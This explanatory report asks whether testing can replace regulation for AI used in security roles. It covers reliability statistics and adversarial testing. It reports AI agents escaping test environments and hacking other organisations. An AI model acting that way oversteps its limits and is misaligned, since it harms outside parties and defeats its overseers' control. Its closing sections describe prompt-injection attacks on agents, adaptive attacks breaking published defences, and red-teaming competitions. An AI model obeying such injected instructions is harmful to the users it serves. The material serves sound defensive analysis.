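# Can testing substitute for regulation when AI is used in security roles?

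## What would it mean to test AI instead of regulating it?

Armies, police forces and schools use artificial intelligence (AI) in security roles, which means using it to protect against, detect or fight hostile people. These roles include network defence, military targeting, policing, border control and screening for weapons. Makers and buyers commonly test such systems before putting them into service. The policy question is whether those tests can replace law, so that a government that sets no standard and keeps no power to refuse or withdraw a system can still have good grounds for confidence in what its soldiers, police and schools deploy.

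Testing AI instead of regulating it means running trials without an outside authority that could act on their results. In many industries testing and regulation go together. Aircraft makers, for example, run long test programmes partly because a regulator will not let them sell the aircraft otherwise.

### Four systems at work

The US Army wants AI agents, programs that plan and act by themselves, to defend its networks. Its pilot scheme, Project Griffin, drew more than 100 bids, and in October 2026 the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for work worth $2.6 million, as Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. The agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond faster than a human analyst can. They could change firewalls and patch vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Army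 seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The Army also wants a record of everything the agents do and control over what they may do. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that administrators must be able to set how confident an agent has to be before it acts, halt pending actions within seconds, and undo commands it has already given.

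In Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and strike targets, a person decides whether to act on the software's output. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the sequence. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An operator picks one, and the software proposes aircraft or weapons that could hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator chooses, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Analysts remain responsible for checking the software's labels, but there are fewer of them per target than there used to be. In one series of exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, Maven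 helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

London's Metropolitan Police mounts cameras on lampposts and compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Staff monitor the cameras remotely, and nearby officers identify the people the software matches. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month pilot in the borough of Croydon, and that police made 173 arrests. That is roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people.

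The weapons scanner at a school door is the simplest of the four. Evolv Express, made by the American company Evolv, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry through it, as Ferguson (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. If an object resembles a weapon, the scanner sounds an alarm and a staff member searches the pupil. More than 800 American schools had one by late 2024, according to a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

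### What sets security roles apart

Ordinary products fail by accident, but in a security role someone is trying to make the product fail. The wind loads on a bridge don't change when engineers publish their calculations, whereas a pupil who wants to bring a knife into school can try several ways of carrying it and keep the one that works. AI can also give an opponent a new target. DefenseScoop reported that Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber systems, told a conference in August 2026 that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

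The owners of these systems have a respectable reason for secrecy, since an opponent could exploit a published list of blind spots. But secrecy also shuts out independent researchers and the people the systems affect. CSIS had to assemble its account of Maven from public demonstrations, press reports, a book of interviews and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the platform. CSIS notes that few people outside the government and its contractors know how Maven works.

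AI used in security roles can also harm people who are not its customers. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, and the maker loses a customer. The people walking through Croydon were not customers, and neither are those whom 100 London officers may now scan with handheld devices, in a trial that Big Brother Watch (2026) criticises for scanning faces without consent. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that four teenagers in Maryland allege in a lawsuit that police officers drew guns on them and handcuffed them after a school's camera-based gun detector reacted to a bag of Doritos, even though the alert had already been cancelled. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible, according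 to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The people in the school had no say in how the software was tested, whatever part it had in choosing the target.

Dissatisfied buyers correct faults in consumer goods tolerably well. This correction is weaker for security systems, because the buyer may be quite content with a system while other people suffer from its mistakes.

### The vocabulary of assurance

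*Pre-deployment testing* is any trial of a system before it enters service, by its maker or anyone else. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally divided it into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether the product meets its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. A face matcher might do well in a developmental test that uses sharp photographs but badly in an operational test with hurried officers on a dark street.

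A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets buyers compare systems. A benchmark for face-matching software, for example, might contain ten thousand pairs of photographs and give a point for each pair that the software correctly judges to show the same person or different people. The score measures average performance on known cases. In *adversarial testing*, also known as red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and search for inputs that make the system fail, looking for the worst case they can find. To test face-matching software, they might try make-up, masks or a doctored photograph on the watchlist.

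*Assurance* is harder to define, because the word covers both confidence in a system and the work of justifying that confidence. The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that a stated harm will not happen, or will happen very rarely, for example no more than once in a million uses. By that standard, halving a system's error rate improves the system but does not by itself assure it. The National Academies report adopts a definition from David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, under which a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. Assurance in this sense does not carry over to a new context, even if the software is unchanged.

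*Governance* means the rules, institutions and powers that decide who may deploy a system, on what evidence, and who answers for it. A sponsored post from the company QA, published by the professional association ISACA, uses aviation to distinguish governance from assurance. Aviation authorities, treaties and airline policies are governance, while the inspections, tests and maintenance checks that show an aircraft to be airworthy are assurance. QA has a commercial motive for recommending more assurance work, but the distinction is sound. The post is also right that either can exist without the other, since rules can go unenforced and technical tests can have no effect on decisions.

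*Certification* connects testing and regulation. It is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets a set standard. A certificate may be optional and serve only as a selling point. It becomes part of a *binding rule* when someone other than the developer can enforce it by refusing permission to deploy, ordering a withdrawal or imposing a penalty.

### Testing a system and testing a model

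"AI testing" can mean two different activities, and it is easy to use evidence from one in an argument about the other. Testers may check how well a complete system does its security job, such as whether a scanner at a particular door finds knives. Or they may check a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, such as whether it could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute study general-purpose models, and a US executive order on voluntary testing also concerns models.

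A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, but it can also be a sign that the model would do a security job badly. A model that failed every hacking task would look safe, but it would probably be poor at defending the Army's networks.

Maven shows how little one result may reveal about the other. At the time of the CSIS account, its language functions ran on Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, while separate image-recognition models drew its yellow boxes around vehicles. Even if testers had proved that Claude gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, they would still not know whether the boxes fall on the right vehicles, or whether a hurried operator notices when one is misplaced.

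However, a general model often becomes a component of a security system, and Bloomfield and Rushby think bodies like the UK institute are useful partly because they can tell the people responsible for such systems about the components. By August 2026, several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. DefenseScoop reported that Sok called the incident a "reality check". Anyone planning to give such an agent control of a firewall would want to know about the incident, which is a reason to test the finished system more carefully but doesn't replace that testing.

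### Three versions of the claim

People who would rather test than regulate may have quite different things in mind.

The boldest position is that passing a test is enough. If the scanner detects a sufficient share of the knives that testers carry through it, the school may install it without further review. This position is right only if the test result reflects everything that matters to the decision.

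A more guarded position adds voluntary commitments. The developer promises to publish its results, let outsiders run their own trials, or withhold a system that performs badly. It risks its reputation and contracts if it breaks these promises. No outsider can compel the developer, so the position depends on what companies and agencies do when keeping a promise costs money or causes delays.

The last position is that testing suffices as a stopgap until legislators know enough to write good rules. Its defenders can accept that rules will be needed but argue that early ones would be bad. This view requires that someone eventually writes the rules and that the harm done in the meantime is tolerable or reversible. The second condition is easier to meet in some roles than in others. The Army can ask for an undo function for firewall commands, but an air strike cannot be undone. By contrast, civil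 liberties groups in London have urged the police to halt deployment of face-matching cameras until Parliament has legislated, SC Media reported.

### Four jobs for any assurance regime

To compare these positions with one another, and with regulation, one needs a yardstick that does not assume the answer. Tate's definition supplies most of it. In Tate's analysis, as the National Academies report summarises it, the level of assurance depends on whose confidence is needed, on how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and on how much the available evidence justifies. Testing bears directly only on the evidence. Add the need to do something with the answer, and there are four jobs, which any regime has to get done whether it is voluntary or binding:

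- set the acceptable risk;
- produce evidence about the system;
- have someone independent judge that evidence;
- act on the judgement, before deployment and afterwards.

The international standards for checking products against requirements divide the work in much the same way. The vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) starts with "selection and determination", followed by "review, decision and attestation" and then "surveillance". ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to certification schemes, puts "specified requirements" before all three.

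The school scanner shows how much of this a test can do by itself. Suppose testers walk through the scanner 200 times with a knife and 1,000 times with an ordinary school bag. At the standard setting, it finds 160 of the knives and raises a false alarm on 50 of the bags. At a more sensitive setting, it finds 190 knives and raises a false alarm on 500 bags. (The FTC alleged a 50% false alarm rate at a school that had turned up the sensitivity of its Evolv scanner.) In a school of 1,500 pupils, the standard setting would miss one knife in five and lead to about 75 needless searches every morning. The sensitive setting would miss one in twenty but lead to about 750 needless searches.

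The test has produced evidence, at least for the two settings tried and the kinds of knife the testers thought to bring, but it has not determined how much risk is acceptable. Whether finding three more knives in every twenty is worth 675 extra searches a day depends on how often pupils bring knives, how the searches affect the school, and whose view counts. More trials would make the figures more precise but would not settle that question.

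Testing also does not settle who should judge the results. If the manufacturer ran the trial and wrote the summary, the school has only the seller's assessment of its own product. A head teacher is independent of the manufacturer but may lack the training to see what the trial left out, and may never receive the raw results.

A test does not give a school the power to act on the result. A school that learns of a bad result has to be free to refuse the scanner or get rid of it. Evolv generally tied its customers to contracts of several years, and it took a settlement with the FTC to offer some schools a way out. By contrast, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania was able to switch off a different AI weapons detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026). Somebody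 also has to keep monitoring the system once it is in use. A school is unlikely to be better placed to do this than the Air Force's operational units, which take over a system once the testers have approved it. The National Academies committee found that those units had neither the staff nor the equipment to monitor an AI model, retrain it and certify it again.

A school district could do all of this by contract, without an act of parliament. It could set a limit for missed knives, pay an independent laboratory to repeat the trial every year, and reserve the right to cancel. This would cover all four jobs for as long as the district chose to enforce the terms, but the pupils who walk through the scanner would not be parties to the contract.

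## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

A school district that limits how often a scanner may miss a knife needs to know how many trials would show that the scanner stays within that limit. The number depends on how rare a miss has to be and how sure the district wants to be. The calculation is easiest when the scanner has found every knife in the trials, which is also the best possible result.

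### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a scanner misses each knife with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in earlier trials. It finds one knife with probability 1 − p, and n knives in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor scanner can therefore get through a short trial by luck. To claim a miss rate below p with 95% confidence, testers need so many trials that a scanner with a miss rate of p would get through all of them only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

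n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes 29,956. For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take 34 years.

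A trial with 200 knives is small by this standard. Even if a scanner found all 200, the trial would show only that it misses fewer than about one knife in 67.

If one of the 2,995 trials fails, the results show only that the failure rate is below about one in 630, at the same level of confidence. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the testers would have to extend the test to a total of about 4,740 trials without a second failure.

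The count also has to include every attempt. A scanner that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If its maker can discard failed runs and start again, the scanner is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts. A buyer who sees only the successful run cannot tell that earlier runs failed.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) according to how often they may fail. It has one scale for functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work continuously. The table lists the limit for each level and the amount of testing that the formula requires at 95% confidence.

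| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

These figures are the minimum for entering each level. Each level spans a factor of ten, so showing that a system reaches the strict end takes ten times as much testing. An ordinary test programme could achieve the on-demand figures. The continuous figures soon become impractical as the level rises, although 100 copies could cover the 34 years for SIL 1 in about four months. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software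 at SIL 4, but also acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The more often people will use a system, the lower its target failure rate should be. A face matcher that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 would have produced about 470 false alerts among the 470,000 people who passed the police cameras in Croydon. Aviation regulators use similar reasoning to set a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a critical system that failed at exactly that rate would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

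### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether better statistics or better design could shorten these times. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses classical statistics to analyze a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years to see it fail, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Even then, one failure would leave them with a large risk of misjudging the system. If they wanted at most a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and a 1% chance of accepting one ten times worse, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

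One shortcut Butler and Finelli examined is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the reliability an aircraft needs. They calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

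Testing faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years shrink to about 16 months. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. It does save time for many AI systems. For example, a tester can run stored photographs through a face matcher much faster than people walk past a camera. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers' method of spotting failures can be trusted.

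Redundancy might reduce the amount of testing needed. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the computer acts on the majority answer, so the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could establish each version's failure rate with a few million trials and use it to calculate the rate for the whole system.

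The weak point is the assumption that versions fail independently. The whole system fails when two versions fail together, so in a system that fails once in a billion hours, joint failures must be at least that rare, and testers would have to wait just as long to learn how often they happen. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run this system for 100 years, see no joint failure, conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

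Experiments with less reliable programs, in which joint failures are common enough to count, give good reason to doubt that different versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. One explanation, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The same should hold for AI. A blurred face in poor light is hard for any face matcher, so if one matcher gets it wrong, a second from another company is more likely to get it wrong too.

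Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. A Bayesian analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. They began with an observer who has no idea how reliable the system is and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

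When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. By the same formula, anyone who wants a 95% chance of one failure-free year must first observe 19 failure-free years.

Engineers are seldom that ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic. So they also considered an engineer who has reasons to trust the system before testing it. In their worked example, the engineer runs the system for 1,000 hours without a failure and then gives it a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must have already put that chance at about 46% before the test. The test added only about four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources, such as evidence about the system's design and construction.

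### What the formula assumes

This arithmetic does not depend on how the software works inside, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a conventional program, provided that the tests meet certain conditions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions in IEC 61508. The tests must contain each kind of demand in the same proportion as real use, each test must be independent of the others, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, with no failures. Because p describes one particular version of a system, the system must not change.

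A system's *operational profile* is the mix of situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. Bishop and Povyakalo show how much a mistake about this profile can matter. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. Only six of the tests involve the rarest kind, because the testers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it actually makes up about 10%, the same results support a claim of at most 40 failures in 1,000, because six successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 40% on that kind of demand. Testers who foresee the problem can solve most of it with only 300 extra tests of the rare kind, which bring the figure down to about 2.2 in 1,000.

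Nuclear engineers can list the events that should shut down a reactor and estimate how often each will occur. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI agent that defends a military network, and an attacker who discovers a rare weakness can trigger it repeatedly. Even a list of situations might be too coarse. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. A tester who tried only one wording of each request would miss those switches.

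Independence between trials is plausible for a reactor's protection software, which restarts from the same state after each shutdown and may go a year between demands. It is less plausible for an AI agent that remembers earlier tasks. Image tests can also lack independence, since 3,000 video frames of the same 30 people are closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. Salako and Zhao (2022) offer a partial remedy, a method for calculating conservative bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence, and illustrate it with a nuclear protection system.

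Detecting failures is also harder in many security roles. In a test that simulates a pipe break at a nuclear plant, the protection system should shut down the reactor, and testers can easily see whether it did. To score a network agent, testers have to know whether each connection it blocked was an attack, and to score a targeting system, they have to know what was in each building it targeted. If testers overlook a single failure in a run of 2,995 tests, they will claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 when the results support only one in 630.

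Finally, developers update AI models often. Strictly speaking, each update creates a new system, and the count of failure-free trials starts again.

### Modest targets and Sizewell B

Daniels and Tudor argue that the assumptions behind statistical testing make it unsuitable for much real software. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini object that their own 1993 argument about the limits of such testing applies only to extreme requirements. Many safety systems have modest requirements, and a simple statistical test can work for those. They fear that engineers who give up on measurement will instead tell people to trust a system because its makers followed good practice.

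Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Software in its primary protection system shuts down the reactor in an emergency, and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. They report that testers put it through 5,000 simulated demands. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, which gives 4,603 failure-free demands, so 5,000 is enough.

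*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test with the same figures at an unnamed reactor. The testers drew each demand at random, first picking a type of accident, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then its details, such as the size and position of the break. The probabilities at both steps reflected what the engineers expected in operation.

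Littlewood and Wright focused mainly on what should happen if the software failed during the test. The regulator would insist on a repair, but they thought that repeating the original test on the repaired version could be too lenient, because it ignores the earlier failure. A failure early in the test suggests that the software may be poor, and a system will eventually pass if the same test can be repeated indefinitely. Under one of their alternative rules, software that failed on the 1,000th demand would have to complete 5,635 more without a failure, compared with about 4,600 in the original test. Under another, based on the probability that the system will complete a given number of future demands without failing, one failure roughly doubles the total number of test demands.

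Accounts differ on why the Sizewell B test took place. Littlewood and Wright report that the utility volunteered it and that it played no part in licensing the reactor. Bishop and Povyakalo describe it as part of a programme that the nuclear regulator required. Either way, the reactor needed a licence, so the utility was not the only judge of whether the software was good enough.

The software's target of one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable only because it had a backup. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) give the requirement for the whole protection system as one failure in ten million demands. Testing the software covered a factor of 1,000, and other safeguards, mainly a simple secondary system that used no computers, had to provide the remaining factor of 10,000. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society considered the 100,000-line program too long and complex to be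 completely reliable and wanted the secondary system upgraded.

The method has since spread through the British nuclear industry. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes a plan to run 50,000 tests on the final protection software for the new Hinkley Point C station, for 99% confidence. By the formula, 50,000 tests without a failure would support a claim slightly better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Draft guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 treated one in 10,000 as the best failure rate that anyone in the industry should assume for safety-critical software.

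Testing smaller devices has a modest cost. Kuball (2024) reports in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* that the energy company EDF tested relays that protect motors in its nuclear plants for about £50,000–70,000, and showed with high confidence that they fail less than once in 100 demands. Such tests can also reveal faults. When EDF ran more than 3,000 tests on a device that should raise an alarm if strain in a component changes too quickly, the device missed some changes just beyond the limit. It was rounding a time setting to the nearest five seconds, which its documentation did not mention. The engineers changed the settings and ran a new set of tests without a failure.

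Many security systems could meet targets like these. A school district that wants a scanner to miss fewer than one knife in 100 needs 299 trials without a miss, which a small team could run in a few days. But few security systems have a backup as good as the one at Sizewell B. School staff can correct a false alarm by searching the pupil's bag, while nothing corrects the error when the scanner misses a knife.

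### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl propose bringing this kind of testing into AI regulation in two stages. First, a public authority decides what probability of failure is acceptable and what range of inputs the system has to handle. The developer then tests whether the system stays below that limit, and an independent body can repeat the test without seeing inside the model. Levy and Perl insist that developers must not set the limit themselves, because it is a judgement about how much harm society will accept. Their certificate would therefore aid regulators rather than replace them.

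The main example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes a photograph in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian and makes many random variants of it by adding some glare, lens damage or visual noise. For each variant, the tester records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, its shape gives the probability that a wrong answer will score high enough to cause a failure. The tester repeats the process for a random sample of photographs and averages the results. A formula called Hoeffding's inequality then gives a limit on how far this average is likely to be from the true one.

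The result is an upper bound only on how often random disturbances of a limited size will turn a right answer into a wrong one. The sample excludes photographs that the network misclassified to begin with, so a pedestrian it misses in a clear picture does not count.

The bell curve lets testers estimate the probability of failures they have never seen, so the method appears to need fewer tests than the 3/p rule requires. But a few thousand scores can confirm the curve's shape only near the middle. They provide very little evidence about its extreme tail, where one-in-a-billion failures lie. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation beyond what testers can observe.

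Levy and Perl set the limit for the braking system at one failure in a billion hours and suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. For a limit of one failure in a billion photographs at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion photographs, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. A computer processing a billion photographs a second would need more than 70 years to test them all. A sharper inequality would reduce the number, but without some assumption about the shape of the distribution, no method can work with fewer than the 4.6 billion trials that the simple formula requires. A limit of one failure in a billion hours is stricter, because a camera takes many photographs in an hour.

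The evidence for the method is better at modest targets. Levy and Perl report that its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In a test on text with random typing errors, it estimated a success rate of 94.44%, and the true rate was 94.61%. That error is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Scores in tests with typing errors also often didn't follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method can't support a formal certificate when that happens. They describe the procedure for the braking system but don't report a measured failure rate, and they leave a full trial on a real system to future work.

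The certificate would apply only to the version and range of inputs that the testers examined, so a significant update would require a new one. It would also cover only accidental disturbances, because Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, following aviation's practice of treating failures as random events. That may be reasonable for glare on a car's camera, but a weapons scanner or a network defence agent is there to stop people who may deliberately attack it.

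## What can adversarial testing show about attackers who adapt?

A failure rate measured on random inputs is a poor guide to how often a system will fail against an opponent who picks the input. Suppose a weapons scanner misses one knife in 1,000 because it cannot detect one unusual design. A pupil who learns which design it is will bring that one, and the scanner will miss it every time.

In adversarial testing, testers look for a knife that a school's AI security system would miss. If they find one, the school learns of a real weakness. If they don't, the value of the result depends on how hard they looked and how skilled they are.

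### A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts

An attacker who knows of no weakness can simply keep trying. Take a filter that screens messages to an AI agent and stops 99.9% of the hostile ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a filter lets through one attempt in 1,000 and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 693 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. To limit an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts to a 5% chance of success, the filter could let through no more than about one attempt in 97,500. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 292,000 trials without a failure.

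The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the AI's security role. A pupil caught with a knife at the school door seldom gets a second try, but a program attacking a network agent can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon unless something stops it.

The same filter can look very good or very bad depending on how testers report the result. Some divide successful attacks by attempts, which gives 0.1% here. Others report the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls Success@N. With N at 1,000, that share is 63%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that success rates vary between sessions, and that comparing different applications by success rate alone can mislead.

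### Attackers who learn from each attempt

Real attackers also learn from their failures. Much of the research on this concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. This matters for the Army's planned network agents because some of the data they read will come from the people they are meant to keep out.

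For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 hostile instructions from real websites and tested a sample of them on AI agents that browse the web, using 1,024 tasks and seven models. They first tried each instruction unchanged. When it failed, a program used the agent's response to revise the instruction and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The third column of the table shows the success rate expected from 64 attempts without any learning, calculated from the original success rate with the formula for independent attempts.

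| Model | Original instruction | 64 independent attempts (calculated) | Revised instruction, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

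Learning helped the attackers a lot against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Against Sonnet 5, they did worse than the formula predicts, presumably because every revision failed on many of the tasks. So the formula is only a rough guide and can err in either direction.

The ranking of the models also changed. The original instructions worked less than a third as often on Kimi K2 as on Sonnet 5. Once attackers could revise the instructions, they succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5. A buyer who relies on a benchmark of fixed attacks can therefore choose the weaker system.

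In many tasks, the attacker only had to change the agent's answer to succeed. When the attacker needed the agent to take an action, such as altering a file or sending a message, the success rate fell to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. These lower rates are more relevant to an agent that controls a firewall.

### Twelve published defences

Developers have proposed many defences against such attacks, and usually test them before publishing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapting their methods to each one. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks had success rates above 90%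 against most of the 12 defences.

One defence was a model trained to ignore injected instructions. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but attackers who adapted succeeded 96% of the time. A filter called PIGuard did somewhat better, but attackers still succeeded 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, relied partly on attackers not knowing about one of its checks. They succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time when they knew its design. Secrecy helped a little, which is some support for security agencies that keep their methods secret, but it did not make up for a weak defence.

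The result also depended on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared their attacks with an automated search on a subset of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A buyer who had paid only for the automated test would have believed that almost a third of the cases were secure.

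Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, which many real attackers lack, and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results show that someone can break these defences, but give little idea of what it would cost a criminal with a modest budget.

### Public competitions and swarms of agents

Public competitions come closer to measuring effort, because the organisers can count attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the company Gray Swan AI ran in spring 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and participants got every model to commit every type of violation that the organisers had set as a target. Attackers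 who hid instructions in data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for those who addressed the agent directly.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20–60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. Every attack had already worked on some model, so these figures apply to an attacker who starts with a good library of known attacks.

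A later Gray Swan competition tested only attacks that hid instructions in data, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also concealed it from the user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

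Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, but the rate varied a good deal between scenarios. If each of the roughly 12,000 attempts against it had had the same chance of success, and participants had spread them evenly over the 37 scenarios, they would have beaten Opus in about 30. They beat it in 13. The average therefore overstates the risk in some scenarios and understates it in those where Opus is weakest, which are the ones an attacker will look for.

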